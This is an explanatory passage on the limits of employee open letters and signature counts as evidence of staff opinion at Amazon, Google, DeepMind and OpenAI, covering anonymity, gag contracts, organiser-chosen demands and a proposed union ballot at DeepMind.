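Fear probably reduces the number of people who sign. In 2020, more than 300 Amazon employees criticised its climate record under their own names, although they believed that company policy put their jobs at risk (Fortune (2020)). Those who signed the 2025 letter gave only their job titles. About half of the signatories of "We Will Not Be Divided" were also anonymous when Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported on it, though the organisers had verified them all. DeepMind's employment contracts forbid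 researchers to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Google has promised easier terms for new employees, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). A named signature under such a contract is better evidence of strong feeling than an anonymous one, but a letter that allows anonymity gives a better idea of how many people agree.

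Organisers choose the demands in an open letter, so signature counts don't show which concerns matter most to signatories. A climate group wrote the Amazon letter, which probably explains why energy is its first demand. The count would be the same even if 700 of the 1,000 signatories had cared only about layoffs. People from outside both companies organised "We Will Not Be Divided" and chose its two limits, which signatories could accept or reject but not add to. Counts can also mix employees with outside supporters. The Amazon letter's page, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *AI Open Letter*, lists over 4,000 outside supporters, four times the number of employees.

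A secret ballot at DeepMind would avoid some of these problems, because staff could vote without their managers or colleagues knowing how. Organisers hope more than half of the 1,200 people in the London office will take part. The ballot would still allow only a yes or no vote on a union, so an engineer worried about drones and one worried about redundancy would cast the same vote.
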